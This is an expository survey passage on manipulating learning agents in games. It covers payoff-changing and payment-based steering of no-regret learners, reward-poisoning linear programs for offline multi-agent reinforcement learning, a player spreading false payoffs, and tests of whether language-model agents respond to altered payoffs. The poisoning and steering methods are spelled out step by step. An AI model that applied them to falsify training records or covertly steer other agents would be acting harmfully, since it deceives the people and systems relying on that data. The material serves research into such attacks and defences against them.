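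The attacker can also replace each payoff at random with either the best or the worst result in the game, choosing the probabilities so that the average stays the same. For instance, a payoff of −0.75 becomes a loss with probability 7/8 and a win otherwise. The rule that a strict pure equilibrium of a win-draw-loss game must be a draw doesn't apply here, because learners respond to average payoffs, which can take any value between a loss and a win.

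### The simulations

Ma and colleagues tested the designs with EXP3.P on four games, averaging the results of five trials for each length. The table gives the share of rounds in which the players chose the target, followed by the average cost per round.

| Game and target | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma: all three volunteer | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 |
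| Tragedy of the commons: each farmer grazes 10 sheep | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: both stay silent | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: Rock against Paper | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 |

The first three games use the interior design and the last uses the boundary design with ε = 0.3. Randomising between wins and losses gave almost the same results, with 88% of rounds on target and a cost of 0.41 per round in the longest run. In theory, the cost is lowest at ε = 0.25, but in the simulations it was lowest with ε between 0.3 and 0.4.

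The designer's average cost per round falls as the game is repeated, but the total keeps rising. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total grows from about 7,100 over 10,000 rounds to about 300,000 over 10 million. A benevolent designer may also spend more than the players gain. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers share a pasture, and the price per sheep falls as they graze more. Together they earn about 58.8 at the equilibrium of 12 sheep each and about 63.2 at the target of 10 each. This gain of about 4.5 per round is less than half the average cost per round in the shortest run.

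The time this takes depends on how often the players act. For programs that choose once a second, 10,000 rounds take less than three hours and 10 million take almost four months. For shopkeepers who set prices once a day, even the shortest run would take 27 years.

### Steering with payments alone

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023), the outsider can only add money. It again knows the game and a limit on the players' regret. It aims for a pure Nash equilibrium that already exists, though the players may have settled on a worse one.

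With payoffs between 0 and 1, the payment rule in a normal-form game is:

- a player who chooses its target action receives a small bonus b if everyone else does so too;
- it receives 1 + b if anyone else deviates;
- a player who deviates receives nothing.

The larger payment covers the most a player could lose by choosing the target action while others deviate. When nobody else deviates, the target action is already a best reply, and the bonus makes it strictly better. The target action is therefore dominant by at least b.

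The outsider pays the bonus b in almost every round and the larger amount only when someone deviates. If r is the players' combined average regret, players deviate in at most about r/b of the rounds, so the average payment is at most roughly b + r/b. Setting b to √r makes both terms small. For an average regret of 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 and the limit on the average payment is about 0.2. As the game goes on and average regret falls, the outsider can offer a smaller bonus. If total regret over T rounds grows as √T, the limit on the average payment shrinks as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

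The bonus is unnecessary if the target is a strict equilibrium. In the stag hunt from the first section, two hunters who chase hares get 1 each, and two who chase a stag get 4 each. An outsider could promise 1.5 to a hunter who chases the stag alone. Chasing the stag then earns a hunter 0.5 more than chasing hares if the other hunter chases hares, and 2 more if the other chases the stag. The outsider pays only when one hunter chases the stag and the other deviates, so the total payment grows no faster than the hunters' regret.

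But the outsider cannot limit its total spending in advance. Suppose the hunters chase hares whenever that is still an equilibrium under the current payments. To upset the equilibrium, the outsider must offer more than 1 to a hunter who chases the stag alone. One hunter could then chase the stag, collect the money, and go back to hares when the offer ends. The hunters can repeat this until the budget runs out and still be no-regret learners, because each of these rounds adds only a limited amount to their regret. Zhang and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no fixed budget is enough for every game and every group of no-regret learners.

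### Moving between equilibria with a fixed sum

A fixed sum can be enough if players respond only to the previous round. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition*, study players who always choose the best reply to what the others have just done. To get a player to choose something else, the outsider pays the difference between the two payoffs. In the stag hunt, a single payment of 1 to each hunter gets both to chase the stag. Chasing the stag is then each hunter's best reply to the other, so both continue without further payment and the outsider never has to pay more than 2 in total.

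Huang and colleagues consider games in which one player faces several others, as a monopoly faces its customers. The outsider may save money by moving the players through intermediate combinations of actions, but the best route can be hard to find. Even deciding whether a free route exists is NP-complete. The proof uses the same puzzle as the proof about free promises in the previous section. This also means that no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within a fixed multiple of the minimum, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

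The problem can be solved efficiently if either the number of opponents or the number of actions each has is fixed. A fast method also comes within a bounded amount of the minimum, but the bound grows with the size of the game and of its payoffs.

### When the outsider sees only part of the players' strategies

The outsider sees every player's action in a normal-form game, but in a game of several moves it may see only the moves the players actually make. It then cannot reward a player for what they would have done at points the game never reached.

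Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a stag hunt for n players who do not know whether they are hunting alone. Usually, one randomly chosen player hunts alone and gets ½ for a hare and nothing for a stag. Otherwise, all n players hunt together and choose in turn, starting from a random player. The hunt fails if anyone chooses a hare, but if all choose the stag, each gets 1. Everyone always choosing the stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone always choosing a hare.

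Suppose everyone chooses hares. The outsider could get players to switch by paying them for choosing the stag when alone, but it would have to keep paying after they had all switched. It could instead pay a player who starts a group hunt by choosing the stag, if the next player chooses a hare. These payments would stop once everyone chose the stag. But a player starts a group hunt only 1/n as often as it hunts alone, so each payment would have to exceed n/2 to make up for the hares the player gives up.

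Therefore, no fixed limit on individual payments works for every game. If the outsider can raise the limit in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds, they can steer the players with average payments that shrink as T^(−1/8). Cutting this average to a tenth could take 100 million times as many rounds. In most of the games Zhang and colleagues simulated, however, a fixed limit of 8 or less was enough to bring the players to the exact target in a finite number of rounds.

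Steering players to a mixed target can also fail. If two players want to match each other's action, they can keep settling on a matching pair instead of randomising, and Zhang and colleagues show that vanishing payments alone cannot prevent this. If the outsider also sends each player private recommendations, it can steer them to any mixed or correlated equilibrium. It can also search for the best equilibrium while steering, and if it sees the players' full strategies, its average payments shrink as T^(−1/6).

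### Why payments cannot cheaply hold players at other profiles

Ma and colleagues' attacker can make the two sellers price High at an average cost per round that approaches zero, but a supplier that can only add payments cannot. If both sellers price High in almost every round, each could have earned about 8 per round by always pricing Low, and added payments cannot lower that figure. To have no regret, each seller must therefore receive about 8 per round. The game provides only 6, so the supplier must pay each seller about 2 per round, or about 4 in total.

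The same calculation works for any pure target. In the limit, the average payment must be at least Monderer and Tennenholtz's price for the profile, which is zero only if the profile is an equilibrium. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, likewise conclude that Zhang and colleagues' method can reach other outcomes only at a total cost that grows in proportion to T.

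Ma and colleagues avoid this cost because their attacker can lower the payoff for undercutting. The other conditions do not explain the difference, since both papers assume that regret grows more slowly than T and let the outsider know the game and a limit on the regret. Ma and colleagues' attacker also does not make money from fines, because it pays for every reduction that a player experiences.

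In rock-paper-scissors, being able to lower payoffs reduces the cost of steering players. With payments alone, keeping the first player on Rock against Paper would cost 2 per round, because that player could switch to Scissors and win instead of losing. Over 10,000 rounds, the boundary design cost slightly less, at 1.7 per round, but the players chose the target only 34% of the time. Over 10 million rounds, the cost fell to 0.40 per round.

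Information cannot always replace payments either. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The outsider knows the conditions and can send the players public signals. If investing loses money on average, signals and vanishing payments cannot keep both players investing, so the outsider has to keep paying a constant amount per round.

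### Changing what one player observes

Yao and colleagues also leave payoffs at the target profile unchanged, but in games where players choose quantities, such as how much to produce. They consider strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that suitable learning algorithms approach at a known rate. The attacker falsifies only one player's observed payoffs.

Suppose two firms have no production costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. At equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If Firm 2 produces 4, Firm 1 earns x(8 − x) from producing x. To get Firm 1 to produce one unit less, the attacker reports a profit of (x + 1)(7 − x) − 1 instead. The reported profit is highest at an output of 3, where it equals Firm 1's true profit of 15. At the old output of 4, the attacker reports 14 instead of 16.

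Firm 2 responds by producing more, and the attacker adjusts the false reports to match. The firms settle at outputs of about 2.7 and 4.7, where the attacker no longer needs to falsify the reports. Firm 1's profit falls to about 12.4, while Firm 2's rises to about 21.8, so Firm 2 would have a motive to carry out the attack.

Yao and colleagues prove that the total falsification grows more slowly than T. Against the fastest learning algorithms for these games, it grows at most as T^(5/6). Attacking learners that converge faster takes less falsification, because they spend less time away from the new equilibrium. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms, the attack moved all the markets to a new equilibrium, but the shift was smaller with more firms.

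This attacker has less control than Ma and colleagues' attacker. It can move the equilibrium, but to choose the direction it needs to know how the firms' payoffs depend on one another. It must also know the payoff function of the firm it deceives.

### Attackers who do not know the payoffs

In repeated play, a supplier that does not know the sellers' profits can experiment to find how large a rebate it needs. One method is to raise the payment for an action until the player switches to it. However, because learners respond to their whole history, a player for whom an action has done badly over hundreds of rounds may keep avoiding it long after the payment has made it the better choice.

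Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, solve this problem by adjusting the payments after each round. The outsider lowers the payments for actions that the player is choosing and raises them for the others. Suppose a player gets 0.7 from A and 0.3 from B, and the outsider starts by paying 1 for either. The player favours A, so the outsider moves money from A to B. On average, the payments approach 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, at which point both actions are worth 1.5. The outsider can then infer that the original payoffs differ by 0.4, the same amount as the payments. Such differences are enough to predict what the player will do, although the outsider cannot learn the payoffs themselves.

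With several players, the outsider studies one at a time and pays the others to follow its signals. The number of rounds it needs to learn the payoff differences to within an error of e grows as 1/e² and polynomially with the number of action combinations. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because the outsider learns only a little about the payoffs from each round. It pays throughout, so its total payment is roughly proportional to the number of rounds.

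Once the outsider has estimated the game, it can steer the players, adding a little to each payment to allow for errors. Its average net gain, which is its benefit from the players' behaviour minus what it pays them, comes within about T^(−1/4) of the best it could guarantee if it had known the game from the start. The best plan may involve paying indefinitely. For example, a supplier that gained more than 4 per round from high prices would benefit from continuing to pay the sellers to stay at High-High.

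*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* does not assume that the players use a particular no-regret algorithm, but other work on unknown payoffs is more restrictive. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner estimates the players' preferences while adjusting their incentives, but the players already play an equilibrium instead of learning one. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), an attacker falsifies the rewards of a single learner in an unknown environment. The attacker can force its target behaviour at a total cost of o(T), but only when its estimates are good enough to certify that the attack will work.

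A rival seller might have no rebates to offer and no access to the other seller's records, and could then influence the other only through its own prices. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies whether a player in this position can steer a no-regret opponent without full knowledge of the game. The ability to pay matters because, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out, a player who cannot pay generally cannot learn the opponent's payoffs without further assumptions about the game or knowledge of the opponent's algorithm.

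## Games of several steps and poisoned training data

In repeated play, the players face the same payoff table every round unless an outsider changes it. In many other settings, their actions also affect the situation they face next. For example, a seller that cuts its price may start a price war. Markov games model such situations, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as the sequential extension of a single-stage game. At each step, the game is in one of several states, each with its own payoff table. The players' joint action determines their payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. The game ends after a fixed number of steps, H, and each player wants the largest expected total payoff.

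### One table for each state and step

A player in a Markov game has to weigh an immediate payoff against the value of the states that may follow. In a two-player zero-sum game, a single table can hold both. Its entry for actions i and j in state s at step h is

*Qₕ(s, i, j) = Rₕ(s, i, j) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, i, j) vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over all possible next states s′,*

where R is the immediate payoff, P the probability of moving to s′, and v the value of that state under equilibrium play. Nothing follows the last step, so there Q equals R. The players can therefore solve the last tables first, insert their values into the tables one step earlier, and continue back to the start. This procedure is called backward induction. A strategy profile that specifies a Nash equilibrium in every one of these tables is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

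One could instead treat the whole game as a single table in which each action is a complete plan. Wu and colleagues reject this approach in their work on game modification because some equilibria of that table rely on commitments about what players would do in states that play never reaches, and the table is too large to work with.

The bottled-water game from the first section shows how a late payoff can change early behaviour. SpringRow gains an advantage of 1 when exactly one company pollutes, and at equilibrium each company pollutes half the time. Suppose there is also a second year, in which each company decides whether to advertise:

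| | SpringCol: Advertise | SpringCol: Don't |
|---|---|---|
| SpringRow: Advertise | 0 | 3 |
| SpringRow: Don't | −3 | 0 |

The second year is in the scandal state if SpringRow polluted alone in the first year, and in the normal state otherwise. The table above applies in both states, so both companies advertise and the value is 0 either way. The second year therefore doesn't change the first year's equilibrium.

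Now suppose the government makes SpringRow pay SpringCol 1.01 if there is a scandal and both companies advertise. SpringRow still advertises, because it would lose 3 by stopping. But a scandal now costs it 1.01, which changes the first-year table:

| | SpringCol: Pollute | SpringCol: Don't |
|---|---|---|
| SpringRow: Pollute | 0 | 1 → −0.01 |
| SpringRow: Don't | 1 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is now for neither company to pollute, although the government has not changed any first-year payoff. The one-time cost is 1.01, the same as for a direct fine on pollution, and SpringRow never has to pay because the scandal never happens. If only half of such cases came to light, the second-year payment would have to be 2.02.

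### Relax and Perturb over several steps

The version of Relax and Perturb for Markov games treats all the tables together. It minimises the total change to the immediate payoffs R, subject to these conditions in every state at every step:

- in the table Q, the actions in each player's target support tie against the other player's target strategy, and all other actions are worse by at least ι;
- each entry of Q equals the immediate payoff plus the expected value of the next state;
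- every immediate payoff is at least λ inside its permitted bounds.

The attacker can also specify a range for the value of the whole game. The target strategies and the transition probabilities are fixed, so all these conditions are linear. As with a single table, the algorithm then adds a small random multiple of the extended rock-paper-scissors game to each table. This doesn't change the value of any state, so it doesn't affect the tables for earlier steps.

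Wu and colleagues prove that, when payoffs must lie between −B and B, the attacker can install the target if and only if two conditions hold. The players' target supports must be the same size in every state at every step, including states that the target never reaches. The range of acceptable values must also include a value strictly between −HB and HB.

To show that these conditions are sufficient, the proof constructs a game with any permitted value v. Every table is a small extended rock-paper-scissors game with v/H added to each entry. All states at a given step then have the same value, so the players don't care which comes next, and each table has the target as its only equilibrium.

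The same idea works when payoffs must come from a fixed list. Han and colleagues construct a three-value payoff table for pure targets. If the attacker uses this table in every state at every step, all states at a given step again have the same value. Three payoff values are therefore enough for a Markov game of any length, although this construction may change far more payoffs than necessary.

Wu and colleagues tested the multi-step algorithm on random games with ten states, two actions per player and between 1 and 512 steps. They generated five games of each length, with targets that used every action. The longest games have 5,120 tables and 20,480 payoffs. The algorithm installed the target in every game. It changes only payoffs, and Wu and colleagues leave open what an attacker could do by also changing the transition probabilities.

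### When the tables can be solved separately

Wu and colleagues note that the attacker can split the task into one small optimization problem per table and solve these backwards from the last step. This requires that the cost is a sum over the tables, as the one-time cost is, and that the attacker has not specified a range for the game's value. The resulting changes make the target the equilibrium, but not always at the lowest possible cost.

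Suppose the two water companies start at one of two springs, chosen at random. Each spring has its own first-year table, but both lead to the same second-year states. The attacker wants neither company to pollute at either spring and both to advertise afterwards. Working backwards, it finds that both companies already advertise in the second year, so it leaves that year's payoffs alone. It must then change both first-year tables, by 1.01 each, although a single change of 1.01 in the scandal state would have corrected both.

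Solving the tables separately does give the smallest change to the payoffs if the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. The value of later steps is then the same for every entry in a table, so it cannot make one action more attractive than another.

### Falsifying the records

An attacker who cannot change the game may still be able to change what the players believe about it. Offline learners, such as trading programs trained on historical prices, estimate the game from a fixed set of records instead of trying out actions themselves, and then compute an equilibrium. Each record lists a state, the players' actions and the resulting payoffs. In data poisoning, the attacker alters these records before the learners see them.

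Wu and colleagues' data-poisoning paper analyses this attack for two-player zero-sum games using two sets of games. The first contains every game in which the target is the only equilibrium. For a pure target, these are the games whose Q tables make the target a strict equilibrium in every state at every step. The second contains every game that the learners might infer from the records, which they call the attacker's theory of mind. The attack succeeds if every game in the second set is also in the first, so the attacker looks for the smallest falsification of the records that achieves this.

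The second set depends on how the learners deal with uncertainty. Learners who trust the average payoff for each joint action infer a single game. More cautious learners allow for an error of up to ρ on either side of the average, where ρ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and N is the number of records for that joint action. Others estimate the game from part of the data, so the attacker can't predict their averages exactly. The attacker doesn't need to know which method the learners use, as long as it chooses ranges wide enough to include every game they might infer. If the ranges are wider than necessary, the attack still works but may require larger changes to the data.

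For a game of one step with target (a, b), let rₖ be the original payoff in record k, r′ₖ the falsified one, and A(i, j) the average falsified payoff for actions i and j. The attacker solves this linear program:

*minimise Σ |r′ₖ − rₖ| over all records k, subject to*

*A(i, b) + ρ(i, b) + ι ≤ A(a, b) − ρ(a, b) for every i other than a,*

*A(a, b) + ρ(a, b) + ι ≤ A(a, j) − ρ(a, j) for every j other than b,*

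with every falsified payoff within its permitted bounds. These are the conditions for a strict equilibrium, applied to the least favourable values that the learners might consider.

### A small example with penalty kicks

Suppose a kicker and a goalkeeper learn from records of 28 penalties. A goal is worth 1 to the kicker and a save −1. The attacker wants fewer goals, so it targets the outcome where the kicker shoots left and the keeper dives the same way. The learners' error range is 0.2/√N.

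| Kicker, keeper | Kicks | Goals | Average payoff | Learners' range | Average after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 16 | 4 | −0.5 | ±0.05 | −0.5 |
| Left, right | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | ±0.1 | 0.5 |
| Right, left | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | ±0.1 | −0.66 |
| Right, right | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | ±0.1 | −0.5 |

The keeper already prefers to dive left when the kicker shoots left, but the kicker would rather shoot right when the keeper dives left. The kicker's lowest plausible payoff at the target is −0.55, so with a margin of 0.01 the attacker must lower the highest plausible payoff for shooting right to −0.56. This requires the average of the four records to fall by 1.16, for a total change of 4.64.

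Raising the average at the target by the same amount would cost four times as much, because there are 16 records to change, so the attacker has reason to falsify entries with few records. If the learners trusted the averages, the attack would cost 4.04. If each record had to show either a goal or a save, the attacker would have to turn all three goals into saves, at a cost of 6.

With 100 times as many kicks in the same proportions, the learners' ranges would be a tenth as wide, and the average would have to fall by only 1.025. But the attacker would have to alter 400 records, so the total change would rise to 410.

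### Poisoning records of several steps

In a game of several steps, the learners must also estimate how likely each state is to follow each joint action. The attacker changes only the recorded payoffs, so it doesn't affect these estimates, but it must allow for the learners' uncertainty about them. It works backwards from the last step, using the plausible payoffs, transition probabilities and later values to compute the lowest and highest plausible value of each entry of Q. The target's lowest value must be above the highest value of each of the first player's alternatives, and its highest value must be below the lowest value of each of the second player's. Finding the least favourable probabilities is an optimisation problem within the attacker's own, but Wu and colleagues use linear programming duality to turn the whole attack into one linear program.

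The uncertainty builds up from the last step to the first, so longer games require more precise data. An attack provably exists if ρ is at most (B − ι)/4H for every joint action in every state at every step. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.01 and the penalty takers' error range, a game of one step meets this condition with one record of each relevant joint action. A game of ten steps needs 66 records of each in every state at every step to meet it. An attack may also exist when the condition isn't met.

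Falsifying records of later steps can require a smaller total change to the data. Suppose the water companies' records include 100 cases in which SpringRow polluted alone, each followed by a scandal. In the second year, the companies chose each of the four combinations of advertising and not advertising 25 times. Lowering SpringRow's recorded first-year gain from pollution by 1.01 would mean changing 100 records, for a total change of 101. The attacker could instead leave the first-year records alone and lower SpringRow's payoff by 1.01 in the 25 scandal records in which both companies advertised, for a total change of 25.25. Learners who trusted the averages would reach the same conclusion about pollution.

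### The earlier attack with dominant strategies

In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wu, McMahan and colleagues had already designed an attack for general-sum games with any number of players. The attack makes each player's target action dominant in every state at every step.

| | Earlier attack | Later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Games | General-sum, any number of players | Zero-sum, two players |
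| What it installs | A strict dominant strategy equilibrium in every table | A strict Nash equilibrium in every table |
| Records needed | Every joint action | Joint actions in which at least one player chooses the target action |
| Assumption about the learners | They do not choose dominated actions | They find an equilibrium of a game they consider plausible |

With two players and ten actions each, the earlier attack needs records of all 100 joint actions in every state at every step, while the later one needs only 19. The earlier attack needs all 100 because dominance requires comparing payoffs at every joint action. If one is missing from the records, a learner may assign it any permitted payoff, including one that makes the target action worse than an alternative. The attacker cannot prevent this by changing payoffs in other records.

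The data must also be plentiful. For a standard error range, Wu and colleagues calculate how many records guarantee that the earlier attack is possible. One example is a game with ten states, two players with two actions each, and payoffs between −1 and 1, where the margin is 0.01 and the error ranges hold with 95% probability. If the game has one step, 28 records of each joint action in each state are enough. With ten steps, the number rises to about 1,100 records of each joint action in each state at each step.

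The authors also explain why an attacker should not treat the players as separate learners. In their example, Action 1 is better by 1 for both players, whatever the other does:

| | Player 2: Action 1 | Player 2: Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1: Action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the data contain nine records of each cell where the players' actions differ and one of each cell where they match. A player who ignored the other's actions would see an average payoff of 1.2 for Action 1 and 1.8 for Action 2, and would choose Action 2. To make two such players choose Action 1, an attacker would have to falsify records. Learners who take each other's actions into account would choose Action 1 without any falsified records, provided that their error ranges are small enough.

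Making the chosen actions dominant can require large changes to the payoffs when there are many players. In the worst case, the original payoffs favour every other action as strongly as possible. If each player has two actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the data contain one record of each joint action, poisoning a single payoff table requires a total change of more than 8 with two players and more than 10,240 with ten. The paper attributes these large changes to assuming so little about the learners. In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker doesn't need dominance, because a strict equilibrium is unique without it.

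Their bounds for games of several steps are consistent with the example of the two springs. In general, they can prove only that the attack costs at least as much as poisoning the last step, since later changes may make earlier ones unnecessary. The minimum rises to the sum of the costs for all the steps if the learners consider it possible that every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the players do, because later payoffs then give the players no reason to change what they do earlier.

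### Why a mixed target generally fails

In a mixed equilibrium, the actions a player mixes must have exactly equal expected payoffs, and learners who consider a range of games will not find the same ties in all of them. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, both players choose each action half the time. If the first player might win 1.1 instead of 1 when both choose Heads, the second player's equilibrium probability of Heads falls to about 48.8%, so no single mixed profile is the equilibrium of both games. A strict pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium under such differences if they are small enough relative to what each player would lose by deviating.

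Wu and colleagues therefore conclude in the data-poisoning paper that an attacker generally cannot install a mixed target if the set of plausible games has any volume. The attacker can still succeed against learners who trust the averages, because they infer a single game. It can give them records whose averages match a table produced by Relax and Perturb. An attacker that needs only approximate probabilities could also succeed against cautious learners with narrow error ranges, because small changes to a game with a unique mixed equilibrium shift its probabilities only slightly.

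Wu notes in his dissertation that a randomised strategy can be the only equilibrium for several learners but never the only optimal strategy for a single learner. This is true even if the payoffs are known exactly, because when randomising between two actions is optimal for a single learner, always choosing either one is optimal too.

### What the experiments tested

Wu and colleagues tested the later data-poisoning attack on the two one-step games described in the section on pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the data set contained one record for each of the five joint actions in which at least one player chose Rock. The earlier attack could not work on this data set because the other four joint actions were missing.

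In the random version of matching pennies, they also tried the cruder attack, which sets the target's payoff to 0 and gives a deviating player the worst possible payoff. On average, its total change to the recorded payoffs was twice that of the linear program's attack with one record of each joint action, 1.8 times with ten and 2.5 times with 100. The linear program's total change still grew roughly in proportion to the number of records.

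The paper on the earlier attack contains no experiments, and the later paper's tests do not include games of several steps. The evidence that data poisoning works in those games therefore comes from proofs. The proofs assume a finite list of states and learners whose inferences stay within the ranges the attacker expects. They do not cover learners that use neural networks to generalise between states, where a falsified record for one state could affect estimates for others.

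### A player who lies about its own payoffs

The attacker may also be one of the players. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a player in a Markov game who spreads false information about its own payoffs. In the bottled-water game, for example, SpringRow could convince SpringCol that SpringRow would always lose money by polluting. SpringCol would then expect SpringRow to keep the water clean and would have no reason to pollute. SpringRow could then pollute alone and gain 1, instead of the average of 0.5 it gets at the original equilibrium.

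For a given lie, McMahan and colleagues use linear programming and backward induction to find the attacker's best strategy against a cautious victim, assuming the worst case about how the victim responds. They can also find the best lie efficiently if they consider only false payoffs that give the attacker a dominant strategy. The victim then expects the attacker to play that strategy, and the attacker exploits the victim's rational response.

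## Whether language-model agents follow the changed payoffs

The attacks described so far work on players who choose the action with the highest payoff, or who learn to do so from experience. Language-model agents may do neither. They read a description of the game that includes the payoffs, the names of the actions, their order and often a story, and any of these can affect their choice. If the two sellers use such agents to set prices, the supplier's payoff change works only if the agents act on it.

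### What models do with a payoff table

Current models respond strongly to payoffs, but not always as equilibrium theory predicts. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). They played a version of matching pennies in which one prize varied. In the most uneven version, with a base prize of $10, the payoffs were:

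| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row: Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In the even version, Row's prize at Top-Left is 20 instead of 80. Raising it from 20 to 80 should not change how often Row chooses Top at equilibrium, because Column's payoffs stay the same and Row must still choose Top half the time to keep Column indifferent. Column should choose Left less often, one time in eight instead of one time in two.

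For each role and prize level, Foster collected 360 replies from each commercial model and 1,440 from each open-weight one. At the highest prize, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% in an earlier experiment with people. Against an opponent who picks at random, Top earns $45 on average and Bottom only $15, but if the opponent expects Top, they will choose Right. In all 48 replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Haiku only as Column), the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action.

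An attack with a mixed target relies on players randomising between actions that tie, but the models tended to pick the same one. When the prizes were even, Gemma 4 as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. With a random-number tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to equilibrium. The other four models often failed to use the tool or misjudged the probabilities, and a well-informed opponent could still have earned about 4% to 14% more against them than at equilibrium.

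Pure targets look more promising, especially dominant ones. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested models on all 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, presenting each game in four formats. They used older open-weight models, namely two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. Only GPT-OSS-120B reasons before answering. They defined the standard choice in each game as the dominant action if there is one and otherwise usually an equilibrium action. The models made this choice 71% to 89% of the time.

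The agents came closest to equilibrium when both players had a dominant action, and did worse as the game required more reasoning about the opponent. In games with two pure equilibria, the three models that answered immediately reached one of them in 17% to 33% of pairings, compared with 44% to 56% for GPT-OSS. An attacker who leaves a second equilibrium in place therefore runs a large risk that the agents won't play the intended one.

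Larger tables are harder still, at least for small models. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B for equilibrium strategies in unnamed zero-sum games, with 50 games of each size. Even counting the best of four attempts, the model came close to equilibrium in only 34% of two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three games and 2% of five-by-five games, although it did well on familiar named games. After training on solved games with two or three actions, its success rate on five-by-five games rose to 61%. The low figures therefore apply to a small model without this training and don't show a limit of language models in general. An agent that can run code could also pass the table to a solver.

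Models can also predict an opponent's strategy and still respond poorly to it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss to extract the models' predictions about hidden features of a game, such as the opponent's strategy. The models often failed to choose the action with the highest payoff given those predictions, partly because they favoured actions labelled with certain letters. Acting on the predictions would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games.

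### When only the units change

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes no equilibrium. This makes it a clean test, because a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave exactly as before. In Foster's experiment, where the prizes started at $10, increasing them all tenfold moved no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects over a wider range in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Five commercial models each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The models played in five languages, under instructions to be either cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

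| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The only equilibrium of this game is to defect in every round, because the players know when the game ends. No model came close to defecting that often at any payoff scale. Cooperation changed most at fractional payoffs, where GPT and Grok cooperated more as the stakes rose from very low levels, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. An attacker who tested a payoff change with prices in cents could therefore get a different result when the same prices are written in dollars.

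Earlier models responded in similarly odd ways to changed payoffs. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reported in 2025 that GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. It also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when prompted in Vietnamese with penalties a tenth of the original size, seemed to maximise its penalties.

### The story around the numbers

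The words in the prompt can matter more than the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had pairs of identical models play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. The models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the payoffs unusually well. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated when the models answered without reasoning.

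| | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named game, actions called Cooperate and Defect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game's name removed, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called Circle and Square | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The first prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, and removing that statement made little difference. Letting the models reason step by step moved all three towards defection, though unevenly for the two Qwen models. On 48 random games with neutral labels, play was close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B and none for Llama-3-70B, so a larger model does not necessarily play more rationally.

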